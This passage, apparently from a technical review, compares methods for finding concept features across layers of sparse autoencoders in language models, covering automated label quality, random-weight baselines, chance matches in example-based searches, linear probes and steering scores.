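At layer 22, near the middle of the 27B model, the output score of Neuronpedia's labels is no better than guessing. Labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored much worse there than at layer 10, so the problem isn't limited to one labelling model. *SAEExplainer* suggests that features in intermediate layers are inherently harder to describe. A poor SAE at layer 22 could have the same effect, and the paper's tests don't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a label search could miss good features near the middle of the model, where many users look by default.

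The evidence that labels are less reliable in the middle layers is weaker for other models. On Gemma 2 9B the differences are smaller, and with 300 features a score of 70% has a margin of error of about five points. In a separate experiment with less training data, SAEExplainer's labels for layer 29 of that model had a generative accuracy of 41% and an input score of 78%, no better overall than those for layer 20 in the table. On Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia's labels had a generative accuracy of 34% at layer 15, near the middle, and 28% at layer 25.

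Han and colleagues found a different pattern at layers 3, 7, 11 and 23 of three models. The table gives the generative accuracy of labels that GPT-5 wrote in one pass, followed by that of labels revised by their system, SAGE:

| Layer | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.26 → 0.59 |
| 7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.30 → 0.52 |
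| 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.12 → 0.67 |

One-pass labels did worst at layer 23 in all three models. With only ten features per layer, most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop after layer 3 in Gemma 2 2B is large. ConceptViz covers that model, so ConceptViz's counts may be biased towards the earliest layers. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels that ConceptViz uses.

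Paulo and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their scores from fuzzing, detection and a test based on text embeddings were lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. Scores can also differ a lot within a layer. At layer 0, for example, a vague label about nouns for people, places and ideas had a detection score of 0.68, while one about adjectives for expertise scored 0.88.

The tests may disagree because they are sensitive to different mistakes. Han and colleagues describe a feature in Qwen3-4B that responds to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Its one-pass label was broader, covering English negative contractions ending in "n't". A judge sorting ordinary passages could do quite well with this label, since few of the inactive passages would contain any such contraction. But a model writing new sentences from it would often choose the wrong contraction. The scores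 of the one-pass labels for Gemma 2 2B fit this explanation. Across the four layers, simulation scores stayed almost flat (0.68, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.64), while generative accuracy fell by more than half.

The tests could also cause some of the fall. *SAEExplainer* uses sentences of 15 to 30 words, which may be too short to activate a feature that depends on a long context. If such features are more common in later layers, those layers will score worse even when their labels are right. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in label scores to choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline. Comparing layers within one study is therefore safer than comparing layers across studies.

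Output scores are low near the end of the model because labels usually leave out a feature's effects. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. They found no simple description of what activates it, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6.

### Good scores from untrained models

A high label score does not show that a layer has learned anything about the concept in the label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

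In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that a token such as "plant" had no consistent starting vector. The scores then fell nearly to chance.

The control suggests that random models do so well because their activations retain information about the input token. Even with random weights, a transformer starts from the same vector whenever "plant" appears in the input, and some trace of that vector survives in later layers. An SAE can learn this trace as a feature, which a labelling model can easily describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the random models, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained model they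 became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference. Paulo and colleagues' nearly constant scores could likewise hide large changes in what the features respond to.

Other results limit this finding. Anthropic's 2023 work on one-layer models found that label scores separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that text is different, because words and the concepts they express are already sparse in the input. They claim only that average label scores cannot show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. An output score would probably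 distinguish the two better, since a model with random weights outputs gibberish whichever feature one amplifies.

### Testing and revising labels

SAGE treats a label as a hypothesis to test. GPT-5 reads the ten passages on which a feature fires most strongly and proposes four possible labels. For each label, it writes a test text, runs the text through the model being studied and checks the feature's activation. It can then accept the label, reject it, narrow it or try another test. If several different labels pass, the final description includes all of them.

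SAGE's tests can correct labels that make a feature seem more abstract than it is. A one-pass label for a layer 3 feature in GPT-OSS-20B described land-based contexts such as habitats and ecosystems, but the tests showed that the feature responds mainly to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. In a search for "ecosystems", the old label would have wrongly counted in favour of layer 3.

SAGE improved generative accuracy at every layer tested, but it uses the same kind of test to choose its labels. The gains were smaller on simulation, where one-pass labels scored between 0.52 and 0.70 and SAGE's scored between 0.65 and 0.83. Revision did not remove the differences between layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the generative accuracy of SAGE's labels fell from 0.97 at layer 3 to 0.56 at layer 23.

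In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a similar system and tested it on Gemma 2 features at layers 13 and 17. For each feature, they ranked the original label against up to four revised ones on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini revised the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

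These figures are weak evidence that revision improves the labels. If all five labels were equally good, one of the four revised labels would come first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to 80%, and GPT-4o mini's is below it. A fairer comparison would test the original label against only the final revision, on new test sentences.

Correcting a single label can still be useful. One feature at layer 0 had a label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, which was revised to include the informal French phrasing. A search for "French" could have missed the feature under its old label. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando warn that language models are generally worse at writing informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features. If later layers have more of these features, revision may help least in those layers, where the labels are already weakest.

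Revising every label would also take a lot of compute. SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, so a single turn for each of Gemma 2 2B's 426,000 features would take about 11 billion tokens. It makes more sense to search the labels first and then test only the ten or twenty most promising features.

### Labels without the layer number

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to label a feature from its direction and layer number. They used Neuronpedia's labels for Llama 3.1 8B as training data. These included none for layer 3, so a search of the labels could not find any features in that layer.

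The researchers examined 100 cases in which the trained model's label bore no resemblance to Neuronpedia's. They attributed about 44% of them to a bad Neuronpedia label and only 27% to a clear error by the trained model. For example, one feature fires on phrases like "rather than". The trained model correctly described these as comparisons or contrasts, but Neuronpedia's label was about computational and algorithmic processes. Because these were cases of extreme disagreement, the share of bad labels in the whole collection is probably lower.

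Li, Guo and colleagues then tested whether the trained model needed the layer number. When they removed it from 100 prompts, 77.3% of the tokens in the labels stayed the same, compared with 75.2% when they gave a false number. The researchers suggest that similar directions have similar meanings at different layers, so the model can label a feature without knowing its layer. This is plausible, since all the features come from the same residual stream.

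The match rates are hard to interpret, however. They cover only ten tokens per label, and stock openings such as "references to" would match whatever the feature was, while a label that expressed the same idea in different words would count as a mismatch. The model might also recognise the layer from the direction itself. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to identify which token and which block of layers an activation came from, given the activation and the input text. It was right 98.7% of the time. That experiment used full activations, not SAE features, but it shows that a vector can carry information about its layer.

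Li, Guo and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar feature in the training data. They report that searching all layers for that feature worked better than searching only the layer of the feature being labelled. But on Gemma 2 9B, the copied labels scored 32.4 out of 100 with all layers and 33.1 with one, a difference smaller than the standard error. Even a tie gives some support to the idea that similar directions have similar meanings across layers, because otherwise including other layers should have made the labels worse. That support would be weak if the most similar feature was usually in the same layer anyway.

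If similar features recur across layers, their labels can't show which one is best, because features with similar directions can still have different thresholds and so activate on different texts. To choose between them, a user has to compare their activations on the same examples.

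## Testing layers with example texts

An example test compares features by their activations on texts that the user supplies. The user collects some texts with the concept and some without it, runs them all through the model, and looks for features that are active on the first set and inactive on the second. The test doesn't use labels, so it can find a good feature whose label is wrong or missing. The main risk is choosing a feature that fits a handful of texts by chance, since a search through 426,000 features is likely to turn up some.

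### From one prompt to two sets of texts

The simplest version needs only one prompt. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it to find features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had 34 million features, and they listed the ones most active on a single token of a short text. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature responded to that bridge. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. All five fit the prompt, so a user can't tell from the prompt alone which one fits the concept they have in mind.

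Ranking features by strength can also put the relevant ones far down the list. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California contributed to the answer, Sacramento, but ranked 70th and 97th by strength. The strongest features on a prompt often respond to punctuation, syntax or single words.

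Templeton and colleagues therefore moved on to sets of prompts. They kept the features that were active on every prompt about the concept and dropped those that were also active on prompts about something else. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts. Dropping features mattered most for images, because some features fired on almost any picture. When they dropped the features that were active on a photo of Taylor Swift, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first for a photo of the bridge. In one case they also trained a linear classifier on examples of secure and vulnerable code to find features that distinguished the two.

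Templeton and colleagues did all this at only the middle layer because they expected it to contain interesting, abstract features. For some prompts, the features that mattered at that layer mostly concerned the wording of the input or output. The researchers suspected that the interesting computation for those prompts happened before or after the middle layer. Checking this requires running the same search at other layers.

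Neuronpedia offers the single-prompt version without programming. Its "Search via Inference" runs a text through a model and lists the most active features, in several layers at once where the site supports it. Strengths can be on different scales in different layers, so a strength of 40 at one layer and 15 at another does not mean the first layer is a better match. In April 2025 the site added a version that lists the top features for each token. It can hide features that fire too often and the beginning-of-text token, whose activations can be high enough to obscure all the others. Lin points out that this version works with only one SAE at a time, so comparing the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B takes 26 searches, though a script can run them through the site's API.

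Lin's demonstration of the new search also shows why negative examples matter. The search found a feature that seemed to fire on words starting with "z", and the feature fired on all 427 such words that Lin tested from an English Scrabble list. A feature that fired on all words would also have passed this test, and Lin's post mentions no test on words starting with other letters.

### How to score a feature

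One pass through the model produces the residual stream at every layer, so a user can test all the layers on the same texts. For Gemma 2 2B, running all 26 encoders, each with 16,384 features, takes about a billion multiplications per token, fewer than running the model itself.

An SAE gives every feature a separate strength on each token, and the user has to turn these into one number per feature for each text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added up the strengths over all tokens. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens before applying the SAE. *MAxBench* uses only the last token.

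This choice can affect which layer scores best. A sum grows with the length of the text, so if the texts with the concept are longer, many unrelated features will seem to track it. Using the last token puts low-level features at a disadvantage, because a feature for the word "plant" may be zero by the end of the sentence. *MAxBench* also cuts each sentence just before the concept word, as in "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is". The features it finds are active when the model is about to name a country, and may differ from those active when the model reads about one.

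The simplest score is the difference between a feature's mean strength on the two sets of texts:

$$d = \bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}$$

Other scores use a threshold and count the feature as firing when its strength is above it. Suppose that, of the texts with the concept, the feature fires on $h$ (hits) and stays quiet on $m$ (misses). Of the texts without the concept, it fires on $f$ (false alarms) and stays quiet on $r$ (correct rejections). Two common scores are then the F1 score and the Matthews correlation:

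$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + f + m}$$

$$M = \frac{hr - mf}{\sqrt{(h+m)(f+r)(h+f)(m+r)}}$$

Both are 1 for a perfect feature. The Matthews correlation is 0 for a feature unrelated to the concept and −1 for one that is always wrong.

In this invented example, a user looks for vegetation with four texts about it and four about other things. One of the vegetation texts describes oaks and ferns without using the word "plant". Two of the other texts are about factories and call them plants. The table shows the best feature at each of two layers, with a threshold of zero:

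| Feature | Strengths on vegetation texts | Strengths on other texts | Difference in means | F1 | Matthews correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 4 | 9, 8, 7, 0 | 8, 4, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Layer 14 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The feature at layer 4 responds to the word "plant". It fires on both texts about factories but not on the ones about oaks and ferns. It still has the larger difference in means because its activations are larger overall. The difference in means is therefore a poor way to compare layers, though it can help to pick features within a layer.

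Layer 4's feature has an F1 score of 0.67, but a feature that fired on all eight texts would get the same score. F1 doesn't count the texts without the concept where the feature correctly doesn't fire. The Matthews correlation does, and by that measure layer 4's feature is only slightly better than chance.

The score also depends on the threshold. Raising it to 6 for the layer 4 feature excludes one of the factory texts and lifts the Matthews correlation to 0.50. *MAxBench* tries nine thresholds for each feature and keeps the best result. This is fairer to features on different scales, but it also gives every feature nine chances to fit the texts by luck. "MCC" can mean different things in different papers. In *MAxBench* it is the Matthews correlation coefficient, while in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) it is the mean correlation coefficient, which takes the correlation of each concept's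 best feature and averages it over many concepts.

A layer may also represent a concept with several features, none of which covers it alone. One cause is feature absorption, which *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a feature for words starting with S. The feature might fire on 95% of these words but not on the rest, because more specific features fire on them instead. Training SAEs to be sparse encourages this, since fewer features are active when only the specific one fires than when the general one fires too.

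*SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, allows for this with k-sparse probing. It picks the $k$ features with the largest differences in mean activation, trains a linear probe on only those features and reports the probe's accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues use one, two and five features and focus on the results for one. Accuracy is on the same scale at every layer, so it can be used to compare layers even though the features are chosen by their difference in means.

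The top $k$ features may duplicate each other. If layer 4 has separate features for "plant" and "plants", both may rank highly even though the second adds little to the first. A feature for the names of trees would add more, even if it scored lower. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which tests SAEs on images, found that picking the features with the highest F1 scores tends to produce such redundant sets. It instead adds features one at a time, choosing each for what it contributes to the set.

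Baker looks for the smallest number of features, up to 64, that a probe needs to reach 95% of the accuracy it gets with all the layer's features. One could use this number to compare layers, because a layer where the probe needs two features isolates the concept better than one where it needs 40. But the target depends on the layer's own accuracy. If all the features together reach only 60%, a single feature that reaches 57% meets the target, so the user has to check the accuracy as well as the number.

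### Matches found by luck

Suppose a user has 8 texts with a concept and 8 without it, and a feature whose strengths have nothing to do with the concept. Every ordering of the 16 texts by strength is then equally likely. The number of ways to choose which 8 texts come out on top is

$$\binom{16}{8} = 12{,}870$$

and exactly one of them puts all the texts with the concept first. Such a feature therefore separates the two sets perfectly with a probability of 1 in 12,870. Among the roughly 426,000 features of Gemma 2 2B's smaller SAEs, about 33 would do so by luck. A user who looked only for perfect features would find plenty, even for a concept that the model doesn't represent at all.

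The calculation assumes that each feature's ordering is independent of the concept and has no ties. The average of 33 lucky matches would hold even if the features were related to each other. If the features were also independent of one another, a search would usually find between 22 and 45 lucky matches. But neighbouring layers have near-copies of the same features, and if one copy matches by luck, the others probably will too, so one search might find none and another might find a hundred. A lucky match that appears in five layers in a row can easily be mistaken for solid evidence.

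Real features also have many ties, because most are zero on most texts. A feature that fires at random on one text in ten has almost no chance of matching the concept on all 16 texts. But if all 426,000 features were like this, about 920 would fire on at least four of the eight texts with the concept and on none of the others. Each would have a Matthews correlation of at least 0.58, and a user could well mistake it for a decent but imperfect detector of the concept.

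Using more texts makes lucky matches much rarer. With 16 of each kind, there are about 601 million ways to choose the top half, and the expected number of perfect matches by luck falls from 33 to less than 0.001. Imperfect matches become rarer more slowly, so the user should also choose the features on one set of texts and score them on another. A feature that separated the first 16 texts by luck has a 1 in 12,870 chance of separating 16 new ones.

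The new texts have to be separate from the first set. Baker divides image data by whole image, so patches of one image never end up in both sets. For language models, the equivalent is to keep all passages from a document in the same set. Otherwise a feature for an author's name or a recurring phrase could pass both rounds.

Picking the layer with the best held-out score is another search, although a much smaller one, so the winning score tends to overstate that layer's accuracy. With 100 held-out texts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. If 26 layers all had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically score about 96%. The overstatement would be smaller in practice because all the layers process the same texts and so partly share their errors. A lead of two or three points over the next layer is still weak evidence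 that a layer is better, and an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy requires a third set of texts.

Another check is to shuffle the labels that mark which texts have the concept, then repeat the whole search. The best scores from many shuffled runs show how high a score chance alone can produce with these texts and features. This check does not assume that the features are independent, because the shuffled runs include the same near-copies of features.

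Held-out texts do not help if the positive and negative texts differ in something besides the concept. If all the vegetation texts come from gardening forums and all the others from newspapers, a feature for informal writing will separate them, and it will separate new texts from the same sources just as well. The best protection is negative texts that match the positive ones in source, length and style, including some that use the same words in another sense. Texts in another language are a harder test. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers on the SAE features of English texts to detect toxic comments and applied them to other languages. These classifiers performed moderately worse than ones trained in the same language as the test texts, so the features were partly tied to English.

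A feature can also respond to a concept without the SAE having learned it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which core parts kept their random starting values throughout training. Probes limited to the single best feature were about as accurate on some of these SAEs as on fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of random directions, a few will line up with a concept by chance. Testing on new texts does not rule these features out, because they do respond to the concept. Such a feature can be a good detector, but finding one is not evidence that the SAE has learned to isolate the concept. A wider SAE has more chances of such a match, so a comparison between layers should use SAEs of the same width.

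### Scoring a layer by its most specific feature

The examples so far search for a feature and treat the layer as part of its location. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, scored the layers themselves. They wanted to make the chat version of Gemma 3 4B better at number theory by changing only some of its 34 layers. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get the weight changes for each layer. They then used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features per layer to decide which layers should get these changes.

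For feature $j$ in layer $l$, they divided its mean activation on number theory by its mean activation on other subjects. The score of the layer is the highest ratio of any feature in it:

$$\text{spec}(l, j) = \frac{\bar{a}^{\text{target}}_{l,j}}{\bar{a}^{\text{other}}_{l,j} + 10^{-6}}, \qquad \text{SP}(l) = \max_j \, \text{spec}(l, j)$$

A feature with a mean activation of 2 on number theory and 0.25 on everything else would have a ratio of 8. Unlike the difference in means, this ratio does not depend on the scale of a layer's activations.

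Fourteen layers scored at least 4.0. Applying the changes to those layers raised the model's accuracy on 540 number theory problems from 29.6% to 39.4%, while applying them to all 34 layers gave only 30.0%. Lei and colleagues also tried other sets of layers, tuning the strength of the changes separately for each. The rounded accuracies in this table follow from the test statistics they report:

| Layers changed | Number of layers | Number theory accuracy | Maths subjects with a significant gain |
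| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 4.0 or more | 14 | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |
| The same without layers 30 to 32 | 11 | about 39% | 6 of 7 |
| Score of 3.5 or more | 17 | about 36% | 6 of 7 |
| Layers 17 to 27, picked by hand | 11 | about 37% | 3 of 7 |
| Score of 4.5 or more | 11 | about 32% | 0 of 7 |
| All layers | 34 | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |

Choosing layers clearly helped here, but the evidence that this score is the right way to choose them is weaker. The 14 selected layers did better than the hand-picked middle layers by two to three percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly three points. Lei and colleagues did not include 14 randomly picked layers in their comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the score and how much from changing fewer layers.

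The collapse at a threshold of 4.5 is a bigger problem. Raising the threshold from 4.0 removed layers 14, 15 and 24, whose scores of 4.07, 4.09 and 4.21 were the lowest of the 14 layers. Lei and colleagues conclude that these three layers carry essential computation and that the threshold separates specialised layers from the rest. But if a higher score meant a more important layer, removing the three lowest should have done the least damage. Removing layers 30 to 32 instead made almost no difference to performance on number theory, even though they include the highest-scoring layer. The score may help to sort layers into two groups, but these results give little reason to trust it to rank them.

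Lei and colleagues judged layers by their maximum ratio rather than by a count of specific features because they thought one feature with a ratio of 10 was better evidence than twenty with a ratio of 1.5. The two rules rank layers differently. Layer 31 has the highest maximum, 8.80, and 13 features with a ratio above 1. Layer 15 has the most such features, 24, but its maximum of 4.09 is barely enough for selection. ConceptViz also ranks layers by a count, which in the sourdough example hid the one feature that fits. A maximum has the opposite weakness, since it depends on a single feature out of 16,384.

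The formula makes this weakness worse. A feature that fired once with a strength of 5 in 1,000 number theory texts, and never on anything else, would have a mean of 0.005 and a ratio of 5,000. The highest ratio Lei and colleagues report is 8.80, so they probably left out rare features in a way the formula does not show. Anyone who uses the score for a concept search should set a minimum for how often a feature fires and recompute the ratio on held-out texts.

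A concept search also has a different goal, which is to find the layer whose features best detect number theory. Lei and colleagues judged a layer by what happened when they changed its weights, which could favor a different layer. They tested one model and mainly one subject. When they targeted counting and probability, which had about 180 specific features spread over 18 layers, the effects were marginal. They suspect that the method works best when a few features stand out.

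### Which layers have done best

Few researchers have run the same example test at several layers. Gallifant and colleagues tested layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 9, 20 and 31 of both Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments. They summed each feature's strengths over the text, set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on these values. They scored the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each fifth of the data in turn for testing.

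The middle layers usually had slightly higher F1 scores than the early and late ones. This agrees with Smith and colleagues, who also found layer 20 of the 9B model the most reliable for detecting harmful intent. These results give some support for starting with the middle layers, at least for harmful content. However, the classifiers could use all of a layer's features at once, so their scores are weak evidence of which layer has the best single feature. With only three layers tested per model, the scores also can't show whether layer 12 is better than layer 9 or 15.

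Tatsat and Shater found a very different pattern when they tried to predict whether an AI agent was about to need an external tool, such as a search or a calculator, from its activations just before it acted. They ranked the features from six layers of GPT-OSS-20B together. Of the 20 most useful, 13 were in layer 23, the latest one tested, four were in layer 19, and none were in layers 3 or 7. The top features in Gemma 3 27B were also in the later layers tested, 40 and 53.

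Layer 23 may have come first only because requests that need a tool contain more numbers, although a late layer also makes sense for a decision that the model is about to act on. The five strongest features in GPT-OSS-20B had labels about mathematical expressions, numerical data, legal language, numerical sequences and coordinates, and none had a label about tools. Labels can be wrong, so this is only a suspicion. One could test it with requests that are full of numbers but need no tool.

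*AlignSAE* (2025) trains SAEs to give each of a set of known factual relations its own feature, and reports that this works much better in middle layers than in early ones. At layer 0, the right feature was the most active for only 24% of test examples. At layer 6, the best layer, it was the most active for 100%, and for 91% when the phrasing had not appeared in the SAE's training data. Because these SAEs learned from concept labels, the results show where in the model the relations are easiest to isolate, but they don't show where an ordinary SAE would have found them.

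Other benchmarks fix the layer in advance. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, because they wanted to compare types of SAE. *MAxBench* uses one layer for each of its four models: 17 for Gemma 3 1B, 53 for Gemma 3 27B, 27 for Qwen 3.5 4B and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its stated reasons are that meaning is well formed in the middle-to-late layers and that earlier studies had success there. The availability of SAEs also limited the choice, and the paper leaves other layers to future work. Its six concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, and the best layer for days of the week may well differ from the best for plants.

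### Comparison with linear probes

A user who only wants to detect a concept may not need an SAE. A linear probe on the full activation vector can use everything in the residual stream, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Tatsat and Shater compared probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features. On new examples from the dataset used for training, the raw-activation probes predicted the need for a tool more accurately in both GPT-OSS-20B (81.8% against 75.3%) and Gemma 3 27B (81.0% against 71.4%). On a second benchmark, the raw-activation probe was more accurate for Gemma (81.9% against 77.7%), but the SAE probe was more accurate for GPT-OSS (87.6% against 84.7%).

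Gallifant and colleagues, by contrast, report that SAE features often beat a probe on the model's activations. Their comparison gave the SAE an advantage, because its features were summed over every token while the probe got only the last one. A toxic word early in a long comment could easily have affected the summed features more than the last token's activations. Tatsat and Shater averaged over the same tokens for both methods, so their comparison is fairer. Their result also fits better with that of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that simple baselines could match SAE probes.

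SAEs do better when the probe can use only a few numbers. *AdaptiveK* (2025) proposes a new kind of SAE and tests it on 35 classification tasks. Probes using the SAE's best few features were consistently more accurate than probes using the same number of entries from the raw activation vector. A single feature may also stand for something a person can name, which is seldom true of a single entry of the residual stream. Tatsat and Shater similarly argue for keeping the SAE despite its lower accuracy, because it lets an auditor see which features led to a warning.

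Probes can also help to choose a layer for an SAE, because they show whether a low score for the best feature comes from the layer or from the SAE. Suppose a user gets these invented held-out accuracies:

| Layer | Probe on full activations | Best single feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Linear methods can barely detect the concept at layer 6, so a better SAE would hardly help there. At layer 14 they detect it easily, but no single SAE feature captures it. A probe at layer 14 is therefore the right choice for a detector, but anyone who wants a single feature should use layer 18.

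Training one probe per layer takes little compute, so a user could start with probes and search for features only at the layers where the probes do well. Some evidence suggests that this would often lead the user to the right range of layers. For 17 concepts, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares Gemma Scope features with simple concept directions computed from the activations. At the layers where the concepts peaked, the best-matching features had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.84 with those directions. A feature with a similarity of 0.51 could differ considerably from the concept, so the user would still have to test the features themselves.

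If the probes do well but no layer has a good feature, the SAEs may be too small. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their SAE with 34 million features, although the model could list all of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training data were much more likely to have their own feature. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with around a billion working features. An SAE with 16,384 features will therefore lack most rare concepts at every layer, so when looking for a rare concept, it makes sense to try a wider SAE before ruling out a layer.

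## Testing layers by steering the model

Amplifying a feature that detects a concept well may not change the model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia. One SAE feature at layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused to answer, even though the feature seemed well suited to making the model admit ignorance.

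### How steering works

To steer with a feature, one adds its direction to the residual stream at its layer while the model generates text:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \, m \, \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature's column of the decoder matrix, $m$ is the feature's highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is a factor the user chooses. In the toy SAE from the start of this report, the third feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 4.5. For the activation (5, 0), the encoder computes 3, so the feature does not fire. Adding 5 times the direction gives (8, 4), for which the encoder computes 8. The later layers then receive a vector in which the feature is strongly active, although nothing in the text activated it.

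If the steering factor is too small, the text does not change, and if it is too large, the model repeats a few words endlessly. The best factor differs between features and layers, so a comparison at one fixed factor can make a good layer look useless. Researchers usually try several factors for each feature and keep the best.

### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured which features respond to particular tokens and which make the model write those tokens. They first multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's token list, $\ell$.

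The input score shows whether the feature fires on the tokens in its own list. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that are in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score shows whether amplifying the feature makes the model predict a token from the list. The researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplified the feature with a large factor. They then found the highest-ranked token from the list among the model's predictions. With $r$ for its rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they computed

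$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a rank factor of 0.996. The output score is therefore almost the same as the rise in the probability of one token.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. Feature 9508 at layer 8 has various spellings of "primary" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no clear effect on the text. At a high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Feature 8827 at layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

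A few features score high on both, but they often promote words that follow the ones in their lists. A feature at layer 18 with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write about "lenses". Someone who wanted text about contacting people would find this feature by its label, activations and output score, but would get text about lenses.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all, using the SAEs with 16,384 features. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, they tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Most features in the layers between scored low on both.

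A feature that scores low on both can still be useful. Both scores depend on the token list, and a feature for sarcasm may have no characteristic tokens to fire on or promote. Arad and colleagues suggest that features in these layers play intermediate roles. The scores are a good guide for concepts with obvious words, such as hair, but a poor one for tone or style.

### How much filtering helps

To test whether the output score predicts how well a feature steers the model, Arad and colleagues generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings and counted how many were on the feature's token list. Without filtering, texts averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens. Removing the roughly 60% of features with an output score below 0.01 raised the average by around 0.4, and a threshold of 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant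 difference.

Some of this improvement may come from moving to later layers, where output scores are higher. To check, the researchers used only layers 16 to 25 of the 2B model and 24 to 41 of the 9B model. The unfiltered average was about 0.8, and filtering still raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. So searching only late layers helped, but choosing the right features within them helped at least as much.

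This test favours the output score because both count tokens from the same list. A feature that made the model write about ships without using any of its 20 listed words would fail both. A fairer test would use a judge who does not know the list. Arad and colleagues ran such a test on the AxBench benchmark, described in the next part.

Arad and colleagues and *SAEExplainer* both report output scores, but they measure different things. Arad and colleagues test whether a feature promotes recognisable tokens, while *SAEExplainer* tests whether a judge can match the feature's label to the text produced by steering with it. Both sets of results can therefore hold, although they seem to conflict because *SAEExplainer*'s labels had their lowest output scores at 90% depth. For example, the hair feature strongly promotes "hair" but fires on other tokens, so a label based on its activations would probably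 not mention hair, and a judge could not match that label to the steered text.

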